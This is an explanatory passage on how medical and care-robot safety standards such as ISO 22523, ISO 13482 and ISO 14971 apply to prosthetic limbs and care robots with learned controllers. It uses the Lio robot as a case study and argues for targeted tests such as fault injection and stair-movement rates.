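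The most useful requirement for degraded sensing is in IEC 60601-1, under which equipment must stay safe when any single part fails. Fault injection is a natural way to check this in a powered leg. But a learned controller can also give a dangerous output when every part is working, and fault injection doesn't test for that.

IEC 80601-2-78 covers robots that physically help people with impaired movement, but it excludes artificial limbs, for which it refers makers to ISO 22523, and personal care robots, for which it refers them to ISO 13482. A motorised knee that replaces a missing one therefore falls under a limb standard from 2006, even though an exoskeleton that straightens a weak knee can fall under a modern robot standard.

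**ISO 22523** covers matters such as the strength and materials of an artificial limb and the information supplied with it. For leg strength it relies on ISO 10328, in which a machine loads the limb about 3 million times to see whether it breaks. At 3,500 steps a day, that is more than two years of walking. Every simulated step is alike, so the test doesn't cover movements such as turning round on a staircase. Neither standard has a similar test for the software that controls when the knee bends.

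**ISO 13482** covers robots that serve people, support their movements or carry them. The hazards it addresses include collisions, instability, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. It excludes medical devices, so it might not cover the feeding robot if the maker sells it to compensate for a disability. ISO later began revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly.

A newer draft specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, deals directly with learned components. It would adapt established safety engineering to AI, with statistical testing on representative data and a monitor that detects when performance gets worse. It isn't specific to medical devices, so someone would still have to work out how to apply it to a prosthetic leg.

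### What Lio's compliance covered

Lio is a wheeled robot with one arm, made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics for hospitals and care homes. Its developers reported in 2020 that it complied with ISO 13482 and could therefore be tested and used directly in care facilities.

Many of Lio's protections limit the harm if it touches someone. Soft artificial leather covers the robot, its speed and force are limited, and it detects collisions. Laser, ultrasound and other sensors help it avoid obstacles. These measures work in much the same way whether hand-written rules or a neural network chose the movement. This is a strength of the standard, because the padding and the speed limit make contact less dangerous even if the software produces an unsafe movement.

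Compliance is much weaker evidence that the robot makes safe decisions. Suppose a robot like Lio uses learned software to recognise residents, misidentifies one, and hands an ordinary drink to someone who can swallow only thickened liquids. That person could choke even if the robot moved gently throughout. ISO 13482 requires the maker to consider wrong decisions, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for recognising faces or specify how many residents the test should include.

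Lio's developers also quickly added disinfection and a remote check for raised body temperature during the COVID-19 pandemic. Disinfecting a room can introduce hazards that carrying a drink doesn't. A temperature check can do harm without contact, for instance if the robot misses a fever and a sick visitor walks in. Screening people for illness also comes close to a medical purpose, which ISO 13482 doesn't cover. A claim of compliance is therefore informative only alongside a list of the tasks assessed.

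### Do the standards lag behind the machines?

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind advances in the technology. Most of the studies concentrated on physical safety and fewer dealt with standards, so the lag may be partly due to researchers paying standards little attention. The age of some standards also suggests a lag. For example, ISO 22523 came out 16 years before the current Power Knee.

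The opposing argument is that ISO 14971 already covers everything that matters, because it applies to any hazard, whatever the technology. A maker that follows it properly has to consider what happens when a classifier chooses the wrong mode, an electrode comes loose or a retrained network behaves differently, and has to reduce those risks before sale. MammoBot's designers found dozens of serious hazards without a special standard for learned robots. A detailed AI standard could also lock in today's methods just as better ones appear, or encourage companies to meet a numerical target and stop looking for problems.

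This argument is right about finding hazards but less convincing about deciding when a risk is low enough. The flexibility of ISO 14971 makes it suitable for new technology, but also makes a weak test hard to challenge. Two honest companies could follow the standard, one testing its prosthetic leg for 20,000 steps and the other for 4 million, and both conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. An experienced assessor might reject the smaller test, but no outside assessor reviews a Class I knee before sale.

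A few specific tests would probably do more for the safety of these machines than a new general standard for AI. A revised ISO 22523 could require manufacturers to perform fault injection tests, report the rate of dangerous movements on stairs, and repeat both tests after retraining. The standard wouldn't need to specify how the controller works, so the same tests could apply to hand-written rules and neural networks.
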